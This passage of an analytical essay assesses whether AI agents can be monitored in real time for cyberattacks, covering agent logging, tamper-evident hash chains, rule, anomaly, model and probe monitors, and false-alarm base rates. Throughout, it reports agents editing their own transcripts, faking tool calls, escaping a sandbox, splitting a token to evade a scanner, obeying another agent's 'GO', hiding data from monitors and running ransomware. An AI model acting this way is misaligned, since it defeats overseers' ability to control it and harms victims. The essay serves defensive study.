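*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's reasoning as well, including plans it rejected and how retrieved material influenced it. This would be especially useful after a hijacking, when investigators need to find the web page that contained the hidden instruction. When several agents or organisations are involved, the document makes whoever operates the software that coordinates them responsible for keeping the record coherent. That works if there is such an operator, but the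 OpenAI agents that set up their own message board had no official coordinator whose records would have covered it.

### Shared formats

If every company names these fields differently, a monitor built for one company's traces cannot read another's. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, is the main attempt to prevent this. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. Spans can nest, so the spans from a whole run form a tree.

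According to AAIF's *Agent observability*, the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI put a span called invoke_agent at the top, with chat spans for model calls and execute_tool spans for tool calls below it. The spans also record details such as how much text the model processed and why it stopped. In the charity's case, an invoke_agent span would cover the whole job. Below it would be a chat span for the model call that led to reading backup.conf, an execute_tool span for the reading, and another pair for the login. With the helper script, a single execute_tool span would cover both the reading and the login.

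AAIF described the format's conventions as experimental in mid-2026, and Kanerika's *AI agent observability*, a vendor's guide, still listed them as in development in October. Support also varies among products. OpenClaw, an open agent program, has an official plugin that exports its model and tool calls in this format. Hermes, a similar program, relies more on transcripts, and its users have an open request for traces with stable identifiers and links between parent and child steps. For software without built-in support, *AgentTrace* (2026) offers a logging layer that connects to OpenTelemetry and that developers can add without changing the agent's code.

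OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* lets each framework add its own conventions to the common ones, so two companies can both follow the standard and still record different things. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that tracing systems like OpenTelemetry are designed to help engineers debug programs, and do not establish whether anyone authorised a step.

### The study of four frameworks

In 2026, researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined the four most widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build a harness. They found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which humans had approved which tasks. They compared this to a bank that gives a thousand employees access to customers' accounts, changes their badges every day and keeps no record of managers' approvals.

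This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an opinion article in MIT Technology Review. AI agents wrote the summary and a second model checked its sources, but no person read it before publication. The summary does not name the four frameworks or explain how the researchers tested them. The German technology magazine t3n (2026) also warns that common frameworks do not reliably supply the data needed for real-time monitoring, but its article appears to be a version of the same piece, so it is not independent confirmation.

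*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that existing frameworks do not provide logs good enough to reconstruct an agent's path afterwards and attribute it. The survey blames incentives, since the operator would pay for better logs but other people suffer most of the harm from bad ones.

Some evidence points the other way. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) inspected three popular frameworks in October 2026: OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain and LangGraph. The official documentation of all three describes ways to pause an agent for human review, and OpenAI's framework has built-in tracing. This does not necessarily contradict the study, because a framework can wait for approval without recording who gave it. Deployers can add the missing name themselves, but the default still matters because many will presumably never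 change it. Deployers can also switch off a good default, as *Responsibility Boundaries* did with OpenAI's tracing in its own setup to limit the data going to outside parties.

The researchers consider the gaps fixable and propose starting with two kinds of log. An event log would record the agent's identity (with some privacy protection), human interventions, and changes to the agent's permissions or memory. A decision log would record the agent's decisions, including its reasoning and confidence. In their example, an agent recommends refusing a mortgage and a bank adviser confirms the refusal. An auditor should be able to identify both the agent and the adviser, possibly while the case is still open.

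The event log seems more valuable for catching attacks than an agent's stated confidence, which is self-reported. Other software can check a logged event such as a change of permissions.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

On many computers, an agent can edit the record of its own actions, which makes even a complete record of little use. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that an operating system's kernel writes its own audit trail, whereas an agent's transcript sits in files that the agent's tools can modify. The paper tested three command-line agents. Two rewrote their transcripts when running in a bypass mode. When resuming a session, all three loaded a forged entry as though the user had written it. An edit to the log could therefore hide what an agent did and also give it new instructions when the session resumes.

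Recording an agent's actions doesn't necessarily prevent the agent from altering the record. SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, demonstrates a tool called Numbat that hooks into coding agents and records their events and any suspicious findings. By default, Numbat writes these to a file in the user's home folder, which an agent running with the user's full access could probably change.

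The simplest protection is for the recorder to send each entry immediately to another computer, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. An agent that later takes over the first computer can stop new entries or send false ones, but the old entries are safe. This protection depends on the agent not obtaining the second computer's credentials, and OpenAI's agents have obtained credentials belonging to a security tool.

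Write-once storage also protects the log against stolen credentials, because no one, not even an administrator, can change or delete an entry before a set date. The drawback is that it preserves mistakes too, such as a password or a patient's name that should not have been logged.

Chained hashes make changes to a log detectable but do not prevent them. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing one letter of the text produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a chained log, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

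| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:12, read backup.conf | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:15, logged in to archive | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | 10:02:40, copied spending-2019.csv | b290 | 41fa |

Suppose the agent changes entry 2 to "logged in to test machine". The hash of entry 2 becomes 93d5, but entry 3 still contains b290 as the previous hash, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. A capable agent would also recompute entry 3, giving it the new hash e08c, and the chain would look intact again. But if an outside party had already received 41fa, the last hash would no longer match that party's copy. The outside copy also exposes an agent that deletes entry 3. *Auditable Agents* (2026) traces the technique's foundations to work by Crosby and Wallach in 2009.

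*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out what a company should have to show before claiming that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof". Someone must check the signatures and the chain against keys and a checkpoint held by another party, and must test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Even then, the paper considers "tamper-proof" too strong, since the checks reveal tampering but do not prevent it. They also cannot cover events that no second record captured.

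The completeness test matters most for false entries. When OpenAI's agents faked tool calls, the results were false before they entered the transcript, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. Comparing the transcript with the kernel's record could expose them, because the kernel's record would not contain the commands that supposedly ran. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's technology chief, argues that such a mismatch is itself a warning sign. Sysdig also claims that a rogue agent cannot tamper with the company's kernel record. That is plausible for an agent with an ordinary user's rights, but an agent with full administrator rights over the computer might be able to disable the recorder, which is a reason to send kernel records elsewhere too.

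### What storage and search cost

Recording at all four points multiplies the data. If Sysdig's ratio is typical, an agent that takes 1,000 actions leaves about 7,000 process records, before counting files and connections. The provider's record can grow faster than the number of actions, because many harnesses send the whole history of the run back to the model at each step. Storing the repeated text only once limits this growth.

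OpenAI says its review of its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day, which shows how expensive a late search can be. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI already uses AI to sift the data and plans to devote more computing power to the work. OpenAI did not publish how much of the 50 petabytes under review consists of agent traces. Storage is probably the smaller expense. At a rough cloud list price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the data would cost about $1 million a month, while 30 days of searching at the reported rate costs at least $15 million.

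Recording an agent identifier, a task and a list of permissions in every entry could reduce that cost, because a simple query could then pick out the logins that no one had permitted. Without those fields, a person or a model has to read the surrounding text to work out whether a login was part of the task. But a query can search only what someone chose to record in a field, so OpenAI would probably still have needed to read some transcripts in full.

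How long to keep records depends on how late people discover attacks. The Medicare break-in took about two months to discover, and the earliest break-in in Anthropic's tests took up to three, so a company that deleted its records after thirty days would have had none left to search. The six months that EU law requires of deployers of high-risk systems would have covered both.

Longer storage also carries risks, because logs can contain secrets. *Soei* (2026), a study of records from AI coding agents, found 1,326 entries containing secrets in real session logs. In the charity's case, the provider's log and the harness's log would both contain the archive password, so a thief who stole either one could use the password. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of a call's settings and results in place of the text. An investigator with the original file could then confirm that the agent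 read it. But a monitor cannot search a hash for signs of an attack, so it would have to read the text before the system discards it.

Removing names only partly protects privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against recording as much as possible, because an exhaustive trace can contain more information about workers and users than a dispute requires and still be incomprehensible to the people it concerns.

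### Where the second premise holds

A company can meet the premise for its own agents if it sets up recording before they start and keeps at least one record that the agents don't write themselves. Few companies seem to have done so. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. Only 12.5 percent said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, and more than six in ten thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct one agent's actions from the previous day. Salt Labs belongs to a company that sells agent security, so it gains from alarming answers, but even if only half as many needed that long, it would be a serious obstacle to real-time monitoring.

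The premise is weaker for the victim of an attack, who has only the network's record and the records from their own computers. It fails when an attacker runs the model and the harness privately, because the attacker then controls the two records that contain the task.

A monitor needs a record of the agent's permissions even when the trace is otherwise complete. A backup program reads backup.conf and logs in to the archive every night, and it is allowed to. The charity's agent took the same two steps without permission. If the agent's permissions weren't recorded, a monitor could only guess which of the two was the intruder.

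## Telling an attack from ordinary work

The third premise is that a monitor can detect an attack from the records before it does harm. An intruder and a legitimate program can leave the same entries, so the monitor has to compare an agent's actions with something else, such as a list of forbidden commands, a history of normal behaviour or the task that the deployer set. The harder part is doing this across millions of runs in which nothing is wrong.

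### Four methods of detection

Fixed rules are the simplest method. Each rule specifies a pattern in the text of a tool call and what happens when a call matches it. Watcher, a monitor for coding agents made by the AI safety company Apollo Research, comes with about 60 rules. According to Apollo Research's technical guide, *Watcher*, a company might always allow "git status", which only displays the state of a project's files, and always deny a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately.

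Rules work almost instantly, and anyone can check why one matched. But they ignore context. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the example of installing a software package, which may be what the task needs or may bring in malicious code. The guide also lists "cat", a command that displays a file, among the patterns that are safe to allow. The charity's agent could have used "cat" to read the password in backup.conf, and no model or person would have checked the call unless another rule had protected that file.

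Anomaly detection compares new activity with a baseline of ordinary activity, so it doesn't need a list of attacks. To build the baseline, software reduces records of ordinary activity to a few measurements, such as which computers an account contacted, at what hour, and how much data it sent. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the account "backup" has logged in to the charity's archive only between one and two in the morning for the past ninety days. A login at 10:02 would get a high score even if the password was valid. So would a backup that an employee ran by hand before replacing a disk.

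In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the security researcher Stefan Axelsson credits this method with two advantages over rules. It can detect previously unseen attacks and people misusing legitimate access. Its weakness is that an intruder can gradually train the system to treat the intrusion as normal. Agents probably also make the baseline less stable, because a model update can change how thousands of them work overnight.

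A second language model can read the trace and judge whether an action fits the task. It receives a written policy, the deployer's request, the trace so far and the agent's proposed action. It returns a score, usually with an explanation, and the harness blocks the action if the score is too high. Watcher's models score severity from 1 to 10, taking into account whether the user authorised the action, whom it could affect and whether anyone could undo it.

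The score also covers harm that is likely to follow. If a hijacked agent is about to read a file of passwords, nothing has leaked yet, but its next step will probably leak them. This makes the method better suited to real-time monitoring than one that waits for visible damage.

Reading long traces is slow and expensive. Apollo Research found that giving the monitor more of the trace almost always improved its judgement. But tool results make up most of the text, so the company considers leaving them out a reasonable compromise. This is riskier in a hijacking, because the stranger's hidden instruction arrives in a tool result. The shortened trace would still show the charity's agent emailing the donor list, but not the web page that prompted it.

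A monitor can measure the model's internal states instead of reading its text. As a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations while the model handles examples they have labelled harmful or harmless, then train a small program, called a probe, to separate the two groups. During a real run, the probe turns the current activations into a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and it does not depend on what the model writes.

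Only someone who runs the model can take these measurements, however, and a probe may learn to detect the topic of hacking rather than an actual attack. A Russian trade-press article, *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ*, reports that Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal states, stepped up its work on agents after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its most capable released model, lists the method among the alternatives the company is still investigating.

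### From a cheap filter to a person

Reading every action carefully would be slow and expensive, so Watcher starts with its cheapest check, a set of rules, and passes on only the actions the rules cannot settle. In Apollo Research's own traffic, the rules settle 55 percent of actions, so about 450 of every 1,000 would go to a small, fast language model. The company set up this model to pass on doubtful cases, and it sends about 60 of the 1,000 to a larger model. The larger model receives more of the transcript, the small model's assessment and the user's recent decisions in the same session. It stops fewer than one action in 1,000, either by blocking it or by asking the user.

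When Watcher itself blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason so that the agent can try a permitted approach. Apollo Research estimates that the whole chain adds 3 to 5 percent to the cost of running the agent and 6 to 8 percent to the time.

The last person in the chain is the developer who set the agent to work. This works when an agent exceeds its task, because the developer knows what the task was, but it doesn't help when the developer is directing an attack and would approve every step. To catch GTG-1002 this way, a provider would need its own reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies arrange this for agents they use internally. Monitors flag suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers decide whether the activity is concerning and how to respond. These reviews happen after the agent has acted, and human review adds delay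 even when an alarm comes early.

Watcher also has "trailing" monitors, which periodically read a stretch of the session instead of a single call. They look for patterns such as an agent drifting from its task or slowly widening its own permissions. Because no one is waiting for the answer, they can use a more capable model. Apollo Research reserves blocking for harm that is immediate and hard to reverse. Its main example is private data being sent to the public internet. A security flaw in new code can wait for a later check.

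### Why most alarms are false

A monitor's true-positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that it flags. Someone who receives an alarm cares more about precision, the share of alarms that are real. If attacks are rare enough, a monitor can have very low precision despite a very high true-positive rate and a very low false-positive rate.

As an invented example, suppose that agents complete 10 million runs a day, 10 of which are attacks. A monitor catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless runs. A second, stronger monitor then reviews the flagged runs and keeps 90 percent of the real alarms and 1 percent of the false ones.

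| Stage | Attacks | Harmless runs | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9.9 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second monitor | 8.9 | About 100 | 8% |

The general formula is:

precision = (attacks × true-positive rate) ÷ (attacks × true-positive rate + harmless runs × false-positive rate)

Although the first monitor catches 99 percent of attacks, almost all of its alarms are false, because 0.1 percent of ten million is 10,000 and there are only ten attacks. After the second monitor, about 109 alarms a day remain. At fifteen minutes each, checking them would take about 27 hours of staff time a day, which a large company could provide. About eleven of every twelve alarms would be harmless, and one attack a day would still get through.

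*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about ordinary computer networks. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. A later paper by Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99 percent accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

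Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log entries a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten entries. A detector that never misses an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real. If the detector with the lower rate catches 70 percent of intrusions instead of all of them, its precision (the share of alarms that are real) drops only from 66 to 58 percent. Reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than catching the remaining intrusions.

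He was also concerned about how the person receiving the alarms would respond to them. No one had studied this in computer security at the time, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, a rate of 8 percent real alarms is still far too low.

The improvement from 0.1 to 8 percent also depends on the second monitor making different mistakes from the first. Two language models that read the same trace may well both flag the same harmless run. If the second monitor kept 10 percent of the false alarms instead of 1 percent, precision would be below 1 percent. Apollo Research mixes models from different companies partly for this reason. In its experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious, and Claude models can rely too much on their own reasoning.

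Monitoring a group of runs in which attacks are more common also improves precision. If 100 of 1,000 runs were attacks, the first monitor would raise 99 real alarms and about one false one. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet et al.) proposes "agent honeypots", decoy systems built to attract autonomous attackers. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to break into a decoy, so an agent that does is very likely a real concern. But a honeypot detects only the attackers who find it. A provider could also concentrate on runs that use hacking tools, though much of the legitimate security work uses them too.

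### What monitors have achieved in tests

Published results for agent monitors mostly come from the companies that build them, and they measure different things.

| Monitor | Test | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watcher Live, default setting | 1,965 tool calls, with failures inserted into real sessions | 92.9% of severe failures | None on benign calls |
| Watcher Live, cheaper setting | The same | 88.4% of severe failures | Under 1% of benign calls |
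| OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents | Tens of millions of real sessions over five months | Every case that employees reported; overall rate unknown | Rate unpublished; about 1,000 moderate alerts in total, some of them real |
| OpenAI's monitor, comparing two models | 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Unknown | Unknown; it flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks as serious |

Apollo Research built its test from 900 sessions, some its own and some from a collection of coding sessions called SWE-chat. An automated system inserted failures of a chosen severity into the sessions, such as leaking data or deleting shared files. A research scientist labelled more than 100 steps from these sessions by hand. After checking that strong language models agreed with the scientist, the company used them to label many more. Starting from existing sessions makes the test more realistic than an artificial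 exercise, but much of the grading depends on one language model agreeing with another. Apollo Research also adjusted Watcher to do well on these evaluations, so the results are probably somewhat better than a customer would get.

The results also leave out the ambiguous scores from 4 to 7, since they cover only "severe" cases (8 to 10) and "benign" ones (1 to 3). Reading a password file that the task does not need scores 5 if nothing suspicious came before it. Watcher's default threshold is 6, so the charity's agent could have read backup.conf without interruption even if a model had checked the call. The monitor could not have stopped the agent until the login to the archive.

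Even if all 1,965 calls had been benign, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.15 percent, which is higher than the invented monitor's rate. Watcher's rates are also per action, while the invented example's are per run. If the monitor stops one action in 1,000 at random, a session with 200 actions has about an 18 percent chance of at least one interruption.

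The best evidence on false alarms comes from OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, because it was used on real work. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in five months. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions. Many of the alerts reportedly came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system, so the false-positive rate must be even lower.

The number of problems this monitor missed is much less clear. It flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice. It also could not catch agents whose traces it never received. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored employees' coding sessions and many training runs, but it extended monitoring to all evaluations of Astra only afterwards. METR's list of ways a monitor can fail, as The Indian Express summarises it, includes this gap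 in coverage. An action may also fall outside what the monitor is instructed to look for, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it.

The simulation in the last row of the table started from real tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the results of tool calls. The monitor graded each ending from 0 to 4, and gave 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's a 3 or higher. Nobody knew the correct grades in advance, so these figures are flag rates and don't measure the monitor's accuracy.

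At 10 million runs a day, Astra's rate would still produce about 6,300 serious flags. Most would probably concern overeager engineering, which a company may want to know about but which is not a cyberattack. Grade 4, which is meant for behaviour that is part of a larger harmful plan, is the closest to an alarm that a government would want to hear about. Outside synthetic tests, every grade 4 so far has been a false positive, as one would expect from Axelsson's argument, given how rare such behaviour is.

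### Attacks that resemble legitimate work

Authorised security testing is an obvious source of false alarms because testers scan a company's systems, try passwords and write code that can break in, just as criminals do. The owner has agreed to the testing, but usually in a contract that the monitor cannot read. GTG-1002 presented its activity to Anthropic as authorised testing. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by a company that runs simulated attacks for AI laboratories, adds that the activity looked to the targets like the work of a busy engineer.

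A provider could ask customers to prove they control a system, for instance by placing a code on the system's website, before the model helps them attack it. Irregular recommends limiting the most capable features to verified users, which would at least stop anonymous attackers from passing as testers. But honest researchers who study other people's software without a contract would find it harder to qualify.

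Splitting an attack into small tasks, as GTG-1002 did, defeats a monitor that reads one call at a time. Irregular describes a pattern that appears only across the sequence of tasks, which covered more and more of a target, confirmed particular weaknesses, went deeper into the network and then organised the extracted data. To detect this, a monitor would have to link sessions from the same account or about the same target.

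An attacker can make their activity harder to link by using several accounts or restarting sessions that attract attention. Buying access from several providers is even harder to counter, because no provider sees the full sequence unless the providers pool their observations.

Slow attacks cause a similar problem within a single account. Arora suggests flagging an agent that is refused access and tries another way, as in the Medicare case. However, agents also do this in harmless work. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces where an access error or a content policy blocked them. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes. An alarm each time an agent tried again after a refusal would mainly catch agents trying to finish routine jobs, so a monitor would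 also need to consider what the agent was refused and why.

Arora also warns that an agent's powers can grow gradually, as it gains tools and nobody reconsiders whether the original task still justifies them. An anomaly detector that keeps updating its baseline may come to treat each increase as normal. A fixed record of what the deployer first approved would be a better baseline here.

When many agents divide the work, as they did at Hugging Face, each trace may contain only part of the attack. Arora's claim that none of those agents looked suspicious individually seems too strong, since Wijk and colleagues found agents openly discussing the attack in their reasoning. But a monitor reading one trace at a time could not have detected that hundreds of other agents were involved.

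Looking for signs of contact between agents is a partial solution. On a set of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, 43 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs that OpenAI sampled included speculation about other agents and how to reach them, which was too common to serve as an alarm. For Astra the figure was under 4 percent, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent of runs, so an actual attempt would stand out more. OpenAI did not measure contact between agents working for the same user in the same harness, although it noticed such contact in internal testing.

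The most basic difficulty arises when nobody has written down what the agent is allowed to do. One case that OpenAI's monitor flagged began with a request to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key that the user had not mentioned from the running service and used it to read Slack messages. Some users would be alarmed by this, and others would have used the key themselves.

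OpenAI's system card describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute that suggests how much a written limit can help. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. A monitor could have checked the attacks in those 2 runs against a written rule, but in the other 60 it would have had to infer the limit.

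Some attacks should be easy to tell from ordinary work. Astra sometimes wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to the challenge, and most monitors should be able to flag that without a specific rule. The exact rates may not carry over to real systems, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. Still, writing down an agent's limits takes little work compared with building a better monitor, and Apollo Research already lets customers list boundaries such as which databases are live and which code is public.

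### Can a monitor rely on written reasoning?

Many of these ambiguous cases would be easier to judge if the monitor knew why the agent acted. A model's chain of thought can show the reason, sometimes before the agent acts. But when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

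OpenAI measured this by having Astra perform tasks and a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, researchers gave Astra a hint, and the monitor had to recognise that the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it had to recognise that Astra had cheated on an impossible coding task. The monitor saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. The score combines the true-positive rate with the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly clears. If the two are multiplied, as the measure's name implies, a monitor that achieves 90 percent on each would score 81 percent.

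Astra scored lower than Sol both when the monitor was given only the reasoning and when it was given everything. Much of the gap came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained in tests involving destructive actions and one set of health questions. Astra also described some behaviour more mildly. In a coding task, Sol wrote that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often presented the same workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code.

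Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This is partly reassuring, since Astra's final answers were more open about some of the hints it had used. But in one test, where both models had to smuggle out confidential figures, monitors did better on Astra because it hid the figures clumsily, in conspicuous encoded comments. Sol used subtler methods, such as image captions and the first letters of words.

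Astra can also control its reasoning more precisely than Sol can. Researchers asked models to follow odd instructions while they reasoned, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and Sol 16.1 percent. If a model can control what its reasoning looks like, reasoning that shows no sign of an attack is weaker evidence that the work is ordinary. But following a rule about capital letters doesn't show that a model can conceal a plan, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

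This makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. The monitor in that simulation judged behaviour by reading the chain of thought, so some of the decrease could be due to evidence missing from the chain of thought. Missing evidence is unlikely to explain the whole decrease, because in a separate test that checked what the models did, Sol mounted a substantial attack on forbidden systems in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never attacked them.

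*Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside critique, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company seems to downplay how much of its ability to monitor the model it has lost. The criticism has some merit, because performance also fell for the kind of monitor OpenAI uses in production, which sees everything. OpenAI writes that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

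For cyberattacks, the loss is limited. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating even when a monitor cannot see the agent's reasoning, and an agent cannot break into an archive without leaving a record. The loss matters more for early warnings and for cases that depend on intent, such as the secret key that Astra took while debugging. According to *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ*, some developers deliberately make summaries of reasoning less clear so that competitors cannot train models on them, and a deployer's monitor may have only those summaries.

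### What the third premise can support

The premise is most convincing when a single action is plainly harmful, the deployer has written down the limits, and the person reading the alarm wants the agent to stop. These conditions can often hold when an agent exceeds its task. The premise is weakest when an attacker poses as a security tester and spreads the work over many small tasks, as GTG-1002 did.

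How precise an alarm needs to be depends on the response it triggers. If 8 percent of alarms are real, a provider can reasonably pause each flagged run for a few minutes, because a mistaken pause does little harm. The same alarm would be a poor reason to close a customer's account, and a worse one to tell a rival government that an attack is coming from its territory. If about eleven of every twelve warnings were false, that government would probably soon stop acting on them.

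## Stopping an agent in time

The fourth premise is that someone can act on an alarm before the harm occurs. Software first has to record the agent's action, and a monitor has to recognise it as a warning. A person or a program then has to decide on a response and carry it out. Monitoring works in real time only if

time to record + time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to harm runs from the first action that a monitor could have recognised as a warning.

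A company can make the first two delays very short and still fail to stop an agent in time. If an alarm arrives within a second but nobody is on duty, or the person on duty has no authority to stop the run, the time to decide has no upper limit. OpenAI's responders received an alarm early enough on 27 June but let the test continue.

### Sixty seconds to spare

Suppose an agent takes one action every 5 seconds and does harm 12 actions, or 60 seconds, after the first warning sign. A reviewer who needs 10 minutes to read the trace and decide will finish 120 actions after that sign. A better monitor wouldn't help, because the reviewer would be nine minutes late even if recording and detection took no time.

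Holding the action does help. If the harness waits for the reviewer's answer before it carries out the suspicious tool call, the agent can't use up the 60 seconds, so the reviewer can take 10 minutes or an hour. This works as long as the agent hasn't already started a program that keeps running without it.

Holding actions slows tasks down. If the harness holds 0.1 percent of actions for 10 minutes each, a 500-action task that would otherwise take about 42 minutes takes 5 minutes longer on average, an increase of 12 percent. About six in ten such tasks would finish without any hold, and the rest would lose 10 minutes or more. Holding every action would stretch the same task to three and a half days.

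The company also has to pay the reviewers. At 1,000 such tasks a day, they would have about 500 holds to review. That is 83 hours of reading, enough work for more than ten people, some of whom would have to work at night.

### Alert, hold or block

| Design | Delay | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert while the agent continues | Minutes to hours before anyone steps in | Staff on call; the agent loses no time | The harm comes first |
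| Hold the action until someone approves it | The agent waits for the reviewer, from seconds to hours | Slower tasks and reviewers' time | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Block automatically | Usually seconds | Computing, and some legitimate work stopped | The monitor misses the action, or the agent finds another route |

An alert is enough when the harm builds up slowly or someone can reverse it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where neither was true. Staff had told a research model, built to work alone for very long periods, to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but that could not make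 the information private again, because other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries. An alarm while the model was looking for the hole might have given someone time to step in.

Holding an agent's action for human review depends on the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who keep clicking "approve" stop reading closely. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

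Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent once they had seen fifty or more requests. An automatic reviewer caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic benefits commercially when agents run longer without interruption, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own systems. But the gap between the testers and the reviewer is large, and the testers' decline over a session suggests that holds work best when they are rare.

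The approval also has to come from someone entitled to give it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that it had no authorisation to run code on the company's servers and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this as authorisation and continued, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A harness should therefore accept approvals only through a channel that agents cannot write to.

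Automatic blocking avoids the wait but makes mistakes. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for its automatic reviewer, which wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of real traffic and missed 17 percent of real overeager actions. If the 0.4 percent rate applies to each action, the reviewer would wrongly block about two actions in a 500-action task. These blocks may not disrupt the task much, because the agent can often find another permitted way to do the work.

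The same persistence can lead an agent to use a forbidden method. When a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access token (a digital key), the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. A monitor needs to treat such a sequence of actions as one attempt. Anthropic's product does this in a limited way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that if Claude keeps trying actions that the reviewer blocks, the system eventually asks the user.

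### A repair in 31 seconds

A block may gain very little time if the agent can quickly work out what went wrong. The best-known evidence is an attack that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026) presents it in *JADEPUFFER* as the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a whole ransomware operation, making a victim's data unusable and demanding payment.

The agent entered through a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, then attacked a separate production database server. There it created an administrator account for itself, but the first login failed at 19:34:36 UTC. Twelve seconds later, the agent tried a default password and prepared a new one. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failure, it sent a program that deleted the faulty account and created a working one. The login succeeded at 19:35:18.

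The agent later encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals. The encryption key appeared once on the agent's screen, and the agent never saved or sent it. The victim therefore could not have recovered the items even by paying, and a response after the deletion would have been too late.

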